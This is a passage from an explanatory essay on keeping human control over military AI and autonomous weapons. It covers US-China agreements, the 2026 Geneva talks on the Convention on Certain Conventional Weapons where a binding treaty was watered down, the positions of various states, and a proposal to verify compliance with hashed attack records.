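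Other promises are broader and weaker. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy for the United States, which had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for such decisions. The agreement is still worth having, because a later leader who wanted an automatic system would have to break a public commitment. But it doesn't cover conventional drones. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration that does, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which about sixty countries have endorsed. Those countries say they will test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

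In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the two governments can use it to report a military accident, it might help with both *a* and *c*, since an early call can prevent a wrong judgement and a later one can stop the fighting. But a hotline helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. India had a hotline to Pakistan in 2022 and didn't use it. Whoever answers also has to know what the weapon did, or be able to find out within minutes.

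The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what they had agreed about AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A single drone on a night patrol makes military decisions, but nobody would call its patrol a major operation, so on the narrower reading the agreement wouldn't cover the kind of weapon that sank the patrol boat.

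The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention weapons. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now it is a shared intention that each government can interpret as it likes.

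### One verb in Geneva

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years before their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), their expert group's earlier mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements" of an instrument. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its own report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

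Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text shrank during the last two days. He favours a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him.

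- *Earlier in the week*: a majority backs a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- *Friday afternoon*: a new draft proposes a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law.
- *Friday night*: the protocol becomes an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- *About 2:00 on Saturday*: the text is to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
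- *By 3:30*: "elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president confirmed the dispute over the verb but did not name a country.

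Reports of the main states' positions are consistent on Russia but less clear on some others. The table draws on Løvold, Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*.

| States | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Around 100 countries | For legally binding rules |
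| Russia | Against any negotiation; also held up the agenda on the first day |
| United States | Against binding rules, but looked for a text that everyone could accept |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| China and Iran | For a new protocol, or open to one |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | For a non-binding agreement |

The last row is uncertain because Antena 3 also counts European and NATO states among those that supported or were open to a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Some of these governments may have been willing to discuss a protocol while hoping for something weaker.

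The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It urged governments to negotiate an instrument, as 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee in October. More states supported that call than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because the term "an instrument" is so vague. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted a binding outcome was still possible. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should become a protocol, but Russia or the United States could block that too.

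Even a strong protocol might do little to prevent accidental war. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help if states could agree on how to measure predictability. A ban on targeting humans wouldn't have saved the six sailors, because the drone's target was a boat. The convention was also written for armed conflict. Unless the protocol covers peacetime as well, its rules might not apply to a border drone until it fires.

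Governments that want binding rules could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined either treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all close to Russia, have since left the landmine treaty. A treaty among states that don't expect to fight each other would remove few of the encounters that could start a war, though it might make autonomous weapons harder to sell and less respectable to own.

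### Checking another country's software

Even if the main military powers signed such an agreement, each would still want to know whether the others were complying. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, and new silos take years to build. But a drone that needs human approval before every attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a technician could remove the requirement with a software update that takes minutes. Inspectors who read the drone's code would therefore know little about how it will behave a few days later.

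Inspection also has a military drawback, because it would reveal the thresholds that rivals have good reason to keep secret from each other. Inspectors could not read a neural network line by line, either.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to this problem in 2013. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an international body only a *hash* of the record, a short code computed from it. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anybody later changes the record. After a disputed attack, the state could open that one record and show that nobody had altered it since.

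This could make an honest explanation easier to believe, which lowers *c* and perhaps *a*. It can't show that the record was true when the state sealed it, and a state could leave out an attack that nobody else noticed. A weapon with no link has no operator's screen to record, so its owner would need the short message sent when it fires, or the wreckage. Somebody also has to open the record in time. If a cabinet has an hour to decide, the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand who may ask for the record and how quickly the other side must hand it over.
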